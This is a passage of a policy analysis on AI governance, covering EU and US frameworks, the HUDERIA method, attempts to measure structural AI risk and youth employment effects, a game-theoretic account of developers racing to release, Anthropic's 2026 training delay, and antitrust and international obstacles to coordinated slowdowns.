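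The Act is also poorly suited to the risks that the AI Code's drafters left to it. CDT points out that these duties apply to an AI provider only if it also runs a large enough platform or search engine. OpenAI reported about 120 million European users for ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, far above the threshold, but any duties would apply to that service and not to the model that other companies build into their products.

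### America's voluntary framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, uses sociotechnical analysis as a working method. Its four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. To "map" a risk, an organisation describes the system's purpose, setting and users, and the other people it affects, before measuring anything. The framework's examples of harm range from violations of one person's rights to damage to democratic participation, the financial system and supply chains. A bank that followed the framework carefully would ask who might lose access to credit as well as how accurate its model was.

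But no bank has to follow it. An organisation can adopt only the parts it likes and sets its own tolerance for risk.

In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. The revision is pending, and NIST's website still carries the 2023 text. The instruction doesn't cover the description of AI as sociotechnical, and the main framework contains little about the three topics, mentioning diversity mainly in connection with the workforce. The change could have more effect on a 2024 companion document on generative AI, which lists information integrity as one of 12 risks.

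Voluntary guidance can have legal effect. Under a Texas AI law that took effect in January 2026, a company can escape liability for a violation it discovers through an internal review if it substantially complies with the latest version of that companion document or a similar recognised framework. If NIST removed the topic of false information from the companion, a company could keep this defence without considering the topic. NIST, a federal agency, would then have narrowed a legal incentive in Texas without a vote in the state legislature.

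### HUDERIA, step by step

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states and separate from the EU, adopted its own method in November 2024. HUDERIA is a way to assess how an AI system might affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A city that wanted to use AI to rank applicants for social housing would go through four steps:

1. Analyse the context. The city describes what the system is for, how the supplier built it and where staff will use it. It looks for warning signs, such as applicants who would struggle to appeal, and decides how thorough the rest of the assessment should be.
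2. Involve the people affected. It works out who they are, consults applicants, tenants' groups and housing officers, and corrects the first analysis where they know better.
3. Assess the risks and impacts. For each possible harm, it judges how grave the harm would be, how many people it would affect, whether anyone could reverse it and how likely it is.
4. Plan the response. The city tries to avoid each harm, reduces what it can't avoid, and provides a remedy for people it has hurt.

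It repeats the work when the system or its surroundings change. The Dutch benefits office would have had trouble with several of these steps. At step 2, parents could have told officials about the missing receipts. At step 3, an unaffordable debt would have scored badly for gravity and reversibility, even if officials had thought it unlikely.

HUDERIA assessments directly cover democracy and the rule of law, for example whether councillors can still change housing priorities or whether a judge can review a decision. Most company assessments leave such questions out. However, each HUDERIA assessment still covers only one system in one place. If 300 cities rented the same ranking software, each might reasonably find a small risk, while the supplier gained more influence over housing policy than any council. To see this, someone would have to read all 300 assessments together, and HUDERIA makes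 no one responsible for doing so.

HUDERIA is also guidance. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, requires the states that join to have measures for assessing and reducing AI risks, but they can use a method other than HUDERIA. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London developed the original proposal. Ukraine's digital ministry included HUDERIA among the voluntary tools in its 2024 plans for preparing companies for regulation. Completed assessments are hard to find in public, so there is almost no evidence yet on whether the method changes what governments buy or build.

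### Counting what the documents cover

The gaps in these few documents may be unusual. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) covers a much larger collection, using a language model to sort over 950 documents from the AGORA archive by the risks they cover. CSET, the Georgetown research centre that took part, reports that governance failures, security weaknesses and lack of transparency got the most coverage. The welfare of AI systems, risks from many agents interacting, and the economic and cultural devaluation of human work got the least.

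The researchers chose the model by comparing five candidates with six human reviewers on only six documents, a small check for a collection of 950. Errors are most likely in the unusual documents that discuss rare topics. The counts, like AGORA's own labels, also give little information about substance. "Governance failure" may rank high because almost any document that sets up an oversight body touches on it.

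*Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) looked at fewer documents more closely. It found that 31 US states had set up committees to study AI and that 18 of these had published reports. The reports stressed benefits more than risks across economic sectors, and they tended to treat risks as isolated problems, whereas the research literature emphasised how technical and social causes combine. The committees were still deciding what to recommend, so this omission came before any lobbying over the wording of a bill. The researchers work in human-computer interaction and compared the reports with research from their own and neighbouring fields, so it is less surprising that the politicians fell short.

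*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is the study closest to this question. Covi Franklin scored 21 laws, declarations and company policies on 29 kinds of risk. A document got 0 for ignoring a risk, 1 for mentioning it, 2 for specific requirements or recommendations, and 3 for provisions backed by enforcement. The average of the 609 scores was 0.64. After grouping the risks into eight areas, Franklin found that 58% of the combinations of document and area were at 0 and only 2% were at 3. Economic and systemic risks had the lowest average, 0.30, and alignment and control had the highest, 1.04.

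The companies' own policies had the most lopsided scores. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies each scored 2.3 on alignment and control, while the EU AI Act scored 1.3. On economic and systemic risks, Anthropic's scored 0.3 and DeepMind's 0.0. Each area has three or four kinds of risk on average, so 0.3 probably means that Anthropic's policy mentioned only one of them. Franklin argues that companies write good rules where safety helps them keep selling, but avoid subjects where they are part of the problem, such as market concentration.

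A more innocent explanation is that these policies are meant for deciding whether a model is safe enough to develop or release, and a company can't prevent unemployment by guarding its model's weights. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind set structural risks aside for much the same reason. A score of 0.0 fits both explanations. Either way, a government that relied on these policies would find nothing in them about economic harm.

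The scoring has weaknesses that affect the averages more than the broad pattern. Franklin chose the documents partly for their prominence and relevance to frontier AI, and a different selection could easily change the result. The average treats the gap between silence and a mention as equal to the gap between a recommendation and an enforceable rule. It also lowers a specialised document's score for every subject outside its purpose. A score of 2 can mean either a legal duty or advice, and a 3 means that a document provides for enforcement, whether or not anyone has enforced it. Franklin published the excerpts and reasoning behind the scores, so critics can check individual judgements, but the post doesn't report a second, independent set of scores that would show how much the results depend on one scorer.

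Still, Franklin and the much larger project both found economic effects near the bottom, using different documents and methods. The post dates from April 2026, before the Commission could enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, so it can't show what the new enforcement powers have changed.

### What would settle the question

The AI Office is already due to receive much of the missing evidence on the AI Act, because signatories of the Code report their risk assessments to it. It could publish how many risks from the long list each provider identified, how many remained after the filter and what the provider did about them. That information would show whether any provider kept concentrated power or economic security past step 2 and changed a release as a result. If all of them discarded those risks, the long list would mention structural risks without creating a duty to act on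 them in practice. A court ruling on what "specific to the high-impact capabilities" requires would also help, since the drafters and their critics disagree about it.

For platforms, the test of the law is whether a forced design change reduces the harm. The Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to some of the companies' data. If the Commission made one video platform switch off automatic playback for teenagers, researchers could compare teenagers' sleep and viewing times on that platform with those on a platform that kept it. A decision against a company for a poor risk assessment would also have to survive an appeal before other companies took the duty to assess risks seriously.

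Neither kind of evidence would reveal much about the race between developers, because every duty described here falls on a company or on the user of a single system. A legislature would have to give an actual public authority the duty that the energy regulator had in the hypothetical power grid example to test whether the law can address the race.

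## Whether structural risks can be measured

An authority with a duty to watch for structural risk would need something to measure. The energy regulator in the power grid example had an easy task because testing time can be measured in weeks. There is no agreed unit for the strength of a race between developers, or for how far a country depends on AI. Researchers have proposed several substitutes, the most ambitious of which is an index.

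### Kilian's index

Kilian proposes scoring countries, organisations or the whole world on four dimensions:

- Diffusion is how fast AI is improving and how widely it is spreading, including through open models.
- Integration is how far businesses and armed forces have built AI into their work.
- Policy is whether governments and companies put good rules into practice or refuse to. It also covers a state's record on corruption and on treaties such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.
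- Dependence is how much people and organisations rely on AI, including whether employers still need human workers.

Analysts would convert the measures to a common scale, such as 1 to 100, and combine them into a total. The OECD, the United Nations and Stanford's AI Index already publish much of the data. For subjects such as military use, experts would have to turn press reports into scores. Kilian compares the result to the political risk indices that governments and companies use to judge a country's stability. He says it would track the forces behind AI risks but not measure any particular risk directly.

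The proposal doesn't include weights for the four dimensions, although the choice of weights could determine which of two countries gets the higher risk score. For example, one country might use AI heavily but govern it well, while another uses less AI but has hardly any rules for it.

| | Diffusion | Integration | Policy | Dependence | Total with equal weights | Total with weights of 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15 |
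|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 80 | 60 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 58 |
| Country B | 40 | 50 | 80 | 50 | 55 | 51 |

With equal weights, B looks riskier. An analyst who thinks the spread of AI matters most might use the second set of weights, which makes A look riskier even though nothing in either country has changed. If diffusion and integration get equal weights, and policy and dependence split the rest equally, A looks riskier once diffusion and integration each get more than about 0.29.

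A composite index therefore depends on theory as well as facts. The weight on policy reflects an assumption about how far good rules offset the danger of heavy use, and nobody knows how far they do. A bank can check its credit scores against which customers later fail to repay, but there have been too few AI catastrophes to check an index of structural risk in the same way. A country that scored higher than another on all four dimensions would rank as riskier under any weights. For other comparisons, the publisher could report the range of weights over which each ranking holds.

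The index's components also have problems. Kilian acknowledges that dependence among organisations is quite similar to integration, so the index could count the same office software twice. Surveys also define AI use differently. Genre and Parpais, writing for the Banque de France, report that two-thirds of French firms with 20 or more employees were using generative AI in early 2026. In Canada, 12% of businesses reported using AI to produce goods or deliver services in 2024–25. The French figure is more recent, excludes the smallest firms and includes support work such as administration. If an index combined the two figures, differences between the surveys would appear as differences in risk.

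### Young workers in the United States

Jobs should be much easier to measure than power or trust, because governments have counted them for decades and payroll companies record them every month. Jobs also matter to the structural argument because if thousands of employers use AI instead of hiring beginners, no single employer can do much about the result.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the American payroll company ADP to follow the same set of firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model might be able to do, then compared employment in each group with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

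They found no sign of widespread job losses. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Only about half of that gap comes from the fall in exposed occupations, and the rest comes from growth in the others. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

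Several details point towards AI. The gap was 15% in July 2025 and has widened since. It is largest in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and smaller or absent where they use it as an aid. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found a gap after they accounted for remote work and rising interest rates, and when they left out technology firms. Remote work is another possible explanation because *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?* (Dobson, 2026) reports research suggesting that it makes employers less keen to hire young people. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, cites other American and British studies that found weaker hiring of young people in work exposed to AI.

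Brynjolfsson and colleagues also report details that weaken the case that AI is responsible. The gap shrinks when they account for the education that each occupation requires. Exposed and unexposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample, which overrepresents large firms, than in national surveys. The researchers describe their findings as early indicators and don't claim that AI caused the gap.

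### Denmark's near-zero result

The American data don't show which firms actually use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) collected this information in Denmark for *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers and journalists. They linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours, then compared the changes for chatbot users with those for similar workers who didn't use chatbots. If both groups' pay had risen by 5%, the estimated effect of chatbots on pay would be zero.

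Two years after ChatGPT's release, Humlum and Vestergaard estimated average effects on earnings and hours that were very close to zero, and could rule out effects larger than 2% in either direction. Work itself had changed more than pay, with about 17% of chatbot users at workplaces that promoted the tools taking on new tasks, such as checking AI output.

The most useful finding is that employment of young Danes in occupations exposed to AI declined, as in the United States, but the decline was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't. This is good evidence against the simple explanation that firms buy AI and stop hiring graduates.

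This evidence doesn't completely rule AI out, because a translation agency that has never used a chatbot might still stop hiring if its customers start using one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that firms may change their hiring before they adopt AI, and that adopters may differ from other firms in ways the data don't capture, since firms choose whether to adopt it. The Danish records stop in December 2024, and AI has improved a great deal since then, so they can't show whether the AI agents of 2026 are replacing junior staff.

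### Canada and France

Statistics Canada has twice examined how AI is affecting employment. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026) used the agency's monthly survey of workers. From November 2022 to December 2025, employment grew by roughly 5% among employees aged 15 to 29 and by 10% among those aged 30 to 49. Within each age group, the differences in growth between jobs more and less exposed to AI were not statistically significant. Programming was a partial exception, since the number of coders under 30 stagnated while the number aged 30 to 49 grew.

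The agency's second study, covered in CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026), compared hiring in the six months before November 2022 with the six months before August 2026. The hiring rate for workers under 30 fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs that AI seemed most likely to replace. If AI were the main cause, hiring should have fallen more in the exposed jobs. Tahsin Mehdi, who worked on both studies, named American tariffs, immigration and the after-effects of the pandemic as competing explanations. *The Weakest Link*, a separate report on young Canadians' job prospects, attributes part of the decline to a slowing economy.

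The Canadian and American results conflict less than they seem to. A group aged 15 to 29 includes many teenagers with part-time jobs, so a problem confined to recent graduates could easily disappear in the average. The Canadian category of jobs most open to replacement includes shop assistants as well as accountants. The Bank of Canada used a different measure of exposure and looked at people out of work. It reports that those from highly exposed occupations are increasingly struggling to find a job.

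*Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from DG Trésor, the economics arm of the French finance ministry, concludes that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, partly because too little time has passed. DG Trésor sees an apparent slowdown in young people's employment and some early redundancies in finance and IT. It also warns that firms sometimes blame AI for redundancies they would have made anyway, so a government that counted the layoffs companies attribute to AI would get a misleading total.

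Surveys of firms' expectations about AI and employment give mixed results. In a survey of euro-area firms, the Banque de France (2026) found that manufacturers and service companies that use AI more intensively tend to expect faster employment growth, though this may only be because growing companies can afford more AI. The French firms in Genre and Parpais's survey expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

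### Same software, different institutions

Even perfect data from one country might not apply to another. An insurer with 100 claims clerks might buy software able to do a tenth of their work. The insurer can lay off ten people in a week if the law makes dismissal cheap, but it may wait for people to leave if dismissal is slow and expensive. With five departures a year, it would then hire nobody for two years, and the whole loss would fall on people looking for a first job. Elsewhere, a union might negotiate shorter hours for everyone, and the employment figures would not change.

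The ECB's *AI and the US Labour Market* suggests that the effects probably appeared earlier in the United States, because it has many early adopters and a fairly flexible labour market. This is plausible, but the evidence only partly fits. American firms can dismiss people easily, yet the gap there comes mainly from reduced hiring. Gizmodo's *AI Is Starting to Show an Impact in Early Career Jobs* cites an Irish government report that found the same pattern in Ireland. Denmark fits even less well, because its hiring and firing costs are similar to America's, according to Humlum and Vestergaard.

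The American and Danish results therefore probably differ more because of method than because of labour law. The American study compares occupations, while the Danish one mainly compares AI users with non-users. When the Danish researchers looked at occupations, they saw the American pattern too. Institutions may matter more in France, where permanent staff have stronger protection. To find out, researchers would have to use the same age groups, exposure measures and dates in several countries.

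### Counting incidents

A different approach is to record harm as it happens. The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020, collects reports of harm involving AI, mostly from the press. The OECD runs a monitor that searches the news for such cases. Stanford's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, 56% more than in 2023.

That increase is hard to interpret. If reported incidents double while people use AI three times as much, reported incidents per use have fallen by a third. Reports may also have increased because journalists became more interested in AI. The databases are better at showing that a particular kind of failure keeps recurring than at showing whether AI is becoming more dangerous overall.

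Incident databases are worst at capturing slow change, because each entry needs an event. The American youth employment gap comes mainly from jobs that firms never filled, and not hiring someone doesn't count as an event, so a database could miss the gap entirely. The Dutch benefits scandal does have an entry, but officials had been harming families for years before journalists reported it.

Governments have used incident data successfully where there is a product to inspect. Since 2021 America's road safety regulator has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, and it uses the reports to decide which vehicles to investigate. A regulator can recall a car's software, but it has no product to recall when many employers each hire slightly fewer people because of AI.

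### Diagrams, simulations and scenarios

Causal diagrams are meant to show how such changes build up. In Kilian's example, an arrow with a plus sign runs from race dynamics to conflict, because more racing makes conflict more likely, and an arrow with a minus sign runs from disinformation to trust. The arrows form two self-reinforcing loops, one involving the information people rely on and the other involving unequal power. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* uses simpler flowcharts for six risks, including geopolitical conflict, and deliberately leaves out numbers.

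Such diagrams help people find places to intervene and make them state their assumptions, but they can't show whether a causal link exists or how strong it is. In 2007 Britain's government used one to study obesity, linking more than 100 factors, from food prices to street design. The following year it published a strategy that involved several departments. No government appears to have published anything on that scale for AI.

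In an agent-based simulation, a programmer creates artificial companies, states or people, gives each one rules of behaviour, and runs the program hundreds or thousands of times. Suppose five simulated developers each start with 12 weeks of testing and cut one week whenever a rival launches first. This rule guarantees that testing will collapse. If the programmer adds customers who abandon a developer after an accident, testing may recover. Researchers can use the simulation to work out what follows from each rule, but they need evidence about real developers to know which rule is right.

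Kilian concedes that there is very little work of this kind on AI risk, and warns that a model with too many agents stops being useful. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman used a related mathematical model and found that a race can become more dangerous when the teams know more about each other's progress. This gives governments a reason not to assume that openness between rivals always helps, but the result depends on a simplified race in which the first team to finish wins everything.

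Governments have relied on simulation in other fields. Imperial College London's model of how individual people catch and spread Covid influenced Britain's decision to impose restrictions in March 2020. It drew on data about infections and hospital admissions, though many of the numbers were still uncertain. Someone modelling the AI race has no comparable record of how developers change their testing when a rival gets ahead.

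Scenario exercises, which test policies against several possible futures, depend less on data. Britain's Government Office for Science prepared five AI scenarios for 2030 before the 2023 Bletchley summit. In one, AI disrupts the workforce, and in another it falls short of expectations. It is difficult to trace any particular decision to the exercise. Scenarios can reveal that two ministries each expect the other to handle mass unemployment, but they can't show how likely mass unemployment is, and a vivid story may seem more probable than it should.

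### Letting a language model judge policies

Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, tried to compare far more policies than any group of people could discuss. They studied three harms from generative AI in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Members of the public had suggested 31 measures against political manipulation alone, such as requiring news publishers to disclose their use of AI. Each measure can be included or left out, so there are 2^31 possible packages, or just over two billion.

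The method works like this:

1. A language model takes a short story about the harm, set in the United States about five years ahead, and rewrites it as if a package of measures were in force.
2. A model adjusted to match ratings by members of the public scores how severe and widespread the harm is in each version. The drop in the score counts as the benefit, M.
3. The researchers, who include specialists in law, policy and journalism, rate the cost, C. Public support for the measures gives a third score, D.
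4. A search program looks for packages with a high total of αM − βC + γD, where α, β and γ are weights that the user chooses. It keeps and recombines the better packages instead of trying all two billion.

The program chose a few popular, cheap measures when the three weights were equal, and many more when reducing harm had the most weight. Barnett and colleagues present this as useful because officials can see how their priorities change the result. But this dependence on the chosen priorities is also a weakness, and Kilian's index has a similar one.

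The first two steps have a larger problem. The language model determines how well a policy works in the story, and the scores reflect how bad the public would consider the result. A disclosure rule could score well because it sounds sensible, even if readers ignored every label. Barnett and colleagues state that they measure perceived rather than actual harm reduction. They intend the method to help officials choose which policies to study properly, and don't report that any government has used it.

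### False precision and the cost of waiting

Sceptics can reasonably object that an unreliable score may be worse than none. An official who reads that country A scores 58 and country B 51 may not know that an expert guessed half the inputs. Governments may also target the score itself. If the policy dimension rewards new rules, a ministry can lower its country's apparent risk by passing several weak ones. Even for employment, where the data are much better, it is still an open question how much can be predicted. Assemblée nationale's *Effets structurels prévisibles de l’intelligence artificielle sur le marché de l’emploi* (2026) records a hearing at which French deputies asked specialists what, if anything, they could anticipate.

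One response is to analyse structural risks without scoring them. Sarkar and Faik (2026), in *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics*, propose a five-step analysis of why an organisation designs its AI as it does. An analyst might count phrases such as "return on investment" in company documents, or interview staff, to learn whether commercial or professional values drive decisions. In the later steps, the analyst identifies whom those decisions disrupt and what harm could follow. This avoids a misleading total score, but two analysts could interpret the same company differently. Sarkar and Faik also illustrate the method only briefly, with an AI tutoring system.

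The other response is that a government also makes a choice when it waits for proof. This is the evidence dilemma again. Nearly every American who was 22 to 25 when ChatGPT appeared is now too old for the group that Brynjolfsson and colleagues track. If AI did hold those people back, proof in 2028 will come too late to help them start their careers.

How much proof a government needs depends on the remedy. A subsidy for employers who train beginners could help young people whether the cause of their trouble is AI, tariffs or remote work. A tax on AI software to protect jobs makes sense only if AI is to blame, and could do harm if it isn't. The present evidence justifies monitoring young people's hiring closely and considering policies like the subsidy, but it is too weak to justify ones like the tax. An index total with nothing to check it against is not yet good enough to support either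 kind of policy, although the separate measures inside it could still be worth collecting.

### The data that would settle most

For jobs, the most valuable step would be to repeat the Danish study with records from 2026 and extend it to the United States, Canada and France. Researchers would need to link hiring by age to which firms use AI, when they started and what they use it for. If hiring of beginners fell soon after firms adopted AI, and fell less at other firms, the evidence that AI was the cause would be much stronger. If it fell equally at both, researchers could check whether the firms without AI had lost business to rivals that use it. If they hadn't, the cause would probably be the wider economy.

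Governments could also produce better evidence when they buy AI systems. For example, a tax authority planning to give AI agents to 200 offices could randomly choose 100 to get them first. A year later, differences between the two groups in recruitment, workload and mistakes would be much easier to attribute to the agents than differences between occupations are.

To measure the race between developers, a regulator would need the companies' own records of how long they planned to test each model, how long they tested it, and why they cut any test short. Ten developers that each released three models a year would supply 30 cases annually, which is too few to detect a small effect. But if companies typically halved their testing after a rival's launch, the pattern would probably be visible within a year or two.

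## What stops governments from acting

Some obstacles keep governments from finding out what is happening, while others keep them from acting on what they already know. The collective action problem between developers is mostly the second kind, because the people involved can describe it well. Even if a regulator learned from companies' records that developers test less whenever a rival launches a model, it could still be unable to stop them from doing so.

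### Why each developer releases early

Suppose two developers, A and B, are each about to finish a model. Each can test it fully or release it early. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for each developer. Higher numbers are better.

| | B tests fully | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| A tests fully | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A releases early | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

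If B tests fully, A gets 4 by releasing early and 3 by testing. If B releases early, A gets 2 by doing the same and 1 by testing. Releasing early is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both release early and get 2 each, although they would each get 3 if both tested.

Testing doesn't help much if only one of them does it. If A tests and B doesn't, A's result falls from 2 to 1, B's rises from 2 to 4, and the public still gets B's untested model.

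Now suppose a regulator imposes a penalty of 2 for early release. A developer that releases early gets 2 if its rival tests and 0 if its rival doesn't, while a developer that tests still gets 3 or 1. Testing is now better in both cases, so both developers test. Each gets 3, and neither pays the penalty.

The penalty deters early release only if developers think they are likely enough to be caught. A developer gains 1 by releasing early, so the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught has to exceed 1. A penalty of 2 therefore works only if the regulator catches more than half of early releases, and a regulator that catches one in five would need a penalty above 5.

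Developers might also restrain each other without a regulator, because they compete repeatedly. Developer A could test fully today for fear that B will otherwise stop testing for good. With these numbers, the threat works if each developer values the next round at least half as much as the present one. But a developer that expects the next model to decide the whole race won't value later rounds that much. The threat also fails if B never learns that A has cut its testing.

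Real developers describe their situation in roughly these terms. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories, who include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing down together. This is good evidence that insiders feel the pressure, though it doesn't measure how much the pressure has reduced testing.

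In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) disputes that the payoffs are fixed. He says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, and that those companies then became much more interested in the same practices. If careful companies attract better staff and more customers, testing fully might be worth more than the table shows. The evidence for this is mainly his own account, and he accepts that competition also drives a race to the bottom.

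### One company slows down

Anthropic provided a test of unilateral restraint in November 2026, when its CEO, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

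In a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), who reports this estimate in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks it is slightly too low. Most of the six weeks isn't lost because Anthropic's researchers keep working while the training run waits.

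Anthropic also said that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making later models more capable. Lifland expects the wait to matter more if the company keeps it up, because it recurs with every such model. His group estimates that it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. The law Amodei proposes would start with a wait of 60 to 90 days, which the group estimates would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

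All these figures come from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, and nobody can check them against past cases. They also leave out some of Anthropic's aims. Guarding a model against theft for six weeks could be very valuable even if it delayed nothing. Roger Dearnaley pointed out in the discussion under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work.

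Anthropic's restraint seems to have changed the overall pace very little, as the two-developer example predicts. But the example also predicts that no company will hold back, and Anthropic did. It may have acted on principle, or it may have expected to improve its reputation. It also had enough of a lead to wait. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had observed in September that Anthropic was winning the race whose pace it wanted to limit. A company in third place might have decided differently.

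### Slowing down together may be illegal

The obvious remedy is for developers to agree to slow down together. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed doing this in three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination between governments. Anthropic took the first step, which it could do alone, but Amodei warned that some useful kinds of coordination between companies would be "legally challenging" and would need government support.

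Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to compete less. In Huamani (2026), *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the Associated Press reported that four subscribers to AI services had sued those companies in a federal court in California on 18 September. Amodei had published his essay six days earlier, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind had publicly responded favourably the same day. The plaintiffs say this amounted to an agreement to slow progress, and that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable. They also cite the employees' July statement as a sign that coordination had begun earlier.

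These are allegations, and the plaintiffs have to show that the companies' separate public statements amounted to an agreement. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the plaintiffs built the complaint from those statements. But a lawsuit can discourage cooperation long before a court rules. A company's lawyers might reasonably advise its executives to stop praising a rival's safety proposals.

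The plaintiffs object to what Huamani quotes them as calling "collective restraint", but not to a company slowing down by itself. In the two-developer example, their position would let A test fully alone, which helps little, but would forbid A and B to promise each other that both will test, even though that promise would help a great deal.

AI companies have asked the government for protection from antitrust law. Amodei wanted a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that companies needn't wait for an exemption to begin. By the autumn the request had apparently grown to a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, which companies sought from Congress and regulators, according to the summary of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. "Moat-digging" is business slang for trying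 to keep competitors out. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, also doubted the companies' sincerity.

Antitrust law may be a smaller obstacle than the companies suggest. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they can already work together on safety in several ways. One established route is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. A plan to share a method for testing models would probably pass this review more easily than a promise to delay products.

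A law that requires every developer to test would avoid the antitrust problem, since companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. The plaintiffs told the court they don't object to companies asking for regulation. But President Trump rejected calls for it, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). When the White House and six companies signed their accord eleven days after the lawsuit, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). A promise with no penalty barely changes the numbers in the two-developer example.

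### Nobody to penalise a state

A government can fine a company, but no authority can fine the United States or China. The two countries could therefore bind each other only through a treaty that each trusted the other to keep.

Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London, considers an enforceable treaty politically untenable at present for both the United States and China. The United States sees no reason to limit its companies by international agreement when it could regulate them at home. China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods. Without inspections, neither country could tell whether the other was cheating. This is the same detection problem as in the two-developer example, but with no regulator to solve it.

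Measures that one side takes for its own safety can make agreement harder. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) report in *Global AI governance* that at the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, in 2023, a Chinese delegate said American export controls were undermining the prospects for cooperation. Roberts and colleagues also explain how vague agreements can hide disagreement. All G20 countries support fairness in AI, but in facial recognition the EU took the principle to require bans, while China permitted systems that recognise people's ethnicity.

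The deadlock is only partial. In his November essay, Amodei welcomes White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could prevent a misunderstanding in a crisis without either side giving up any advantage, while a shared limit on development would require much more from both.

Whether American legislation would be enough depends on how long a slowdown would have to last. Amodei thinks developers can make the risks very small with the right choices, and Lifland reads him as believing that a slowdown in the United States would probably be enough. Lifland disagrees because he expects the necessary safety research to take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. Congress could do most of what is needed if Amodei is right, but if Lifland is right, even a perfect American law would leave the main obstacle in place, because China could catch up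 before the research was finished.

### What the United Nations may do

The UN can study the AI race between countries, even if it can't end the race, but its members have limited what it may say. The General Assembly asked its scientific panel on AI for assessments that are relevant to policy but don't prescribe it, a rule taken from the UN's climate panel. The AI panel can therefore report that a few companies control most of the computing power, but not recommend that governments break them up.

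This limit restricts the panel's advice more than its analysis. The panel can still trace how a rival's launch affects testing and compare what happened under different rules. Its brief treatment of the race between developers is therefore due more to a lack of time, expertise and data than to its mandate.

The panel also lacks the support of the United States, the country with the most AI companies. The General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. China and many American allies voted in favour. The American delegation objected that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate and competence. The United States doesn't have to act on the panel's findings, and the panel can't make American developers hand over their records.

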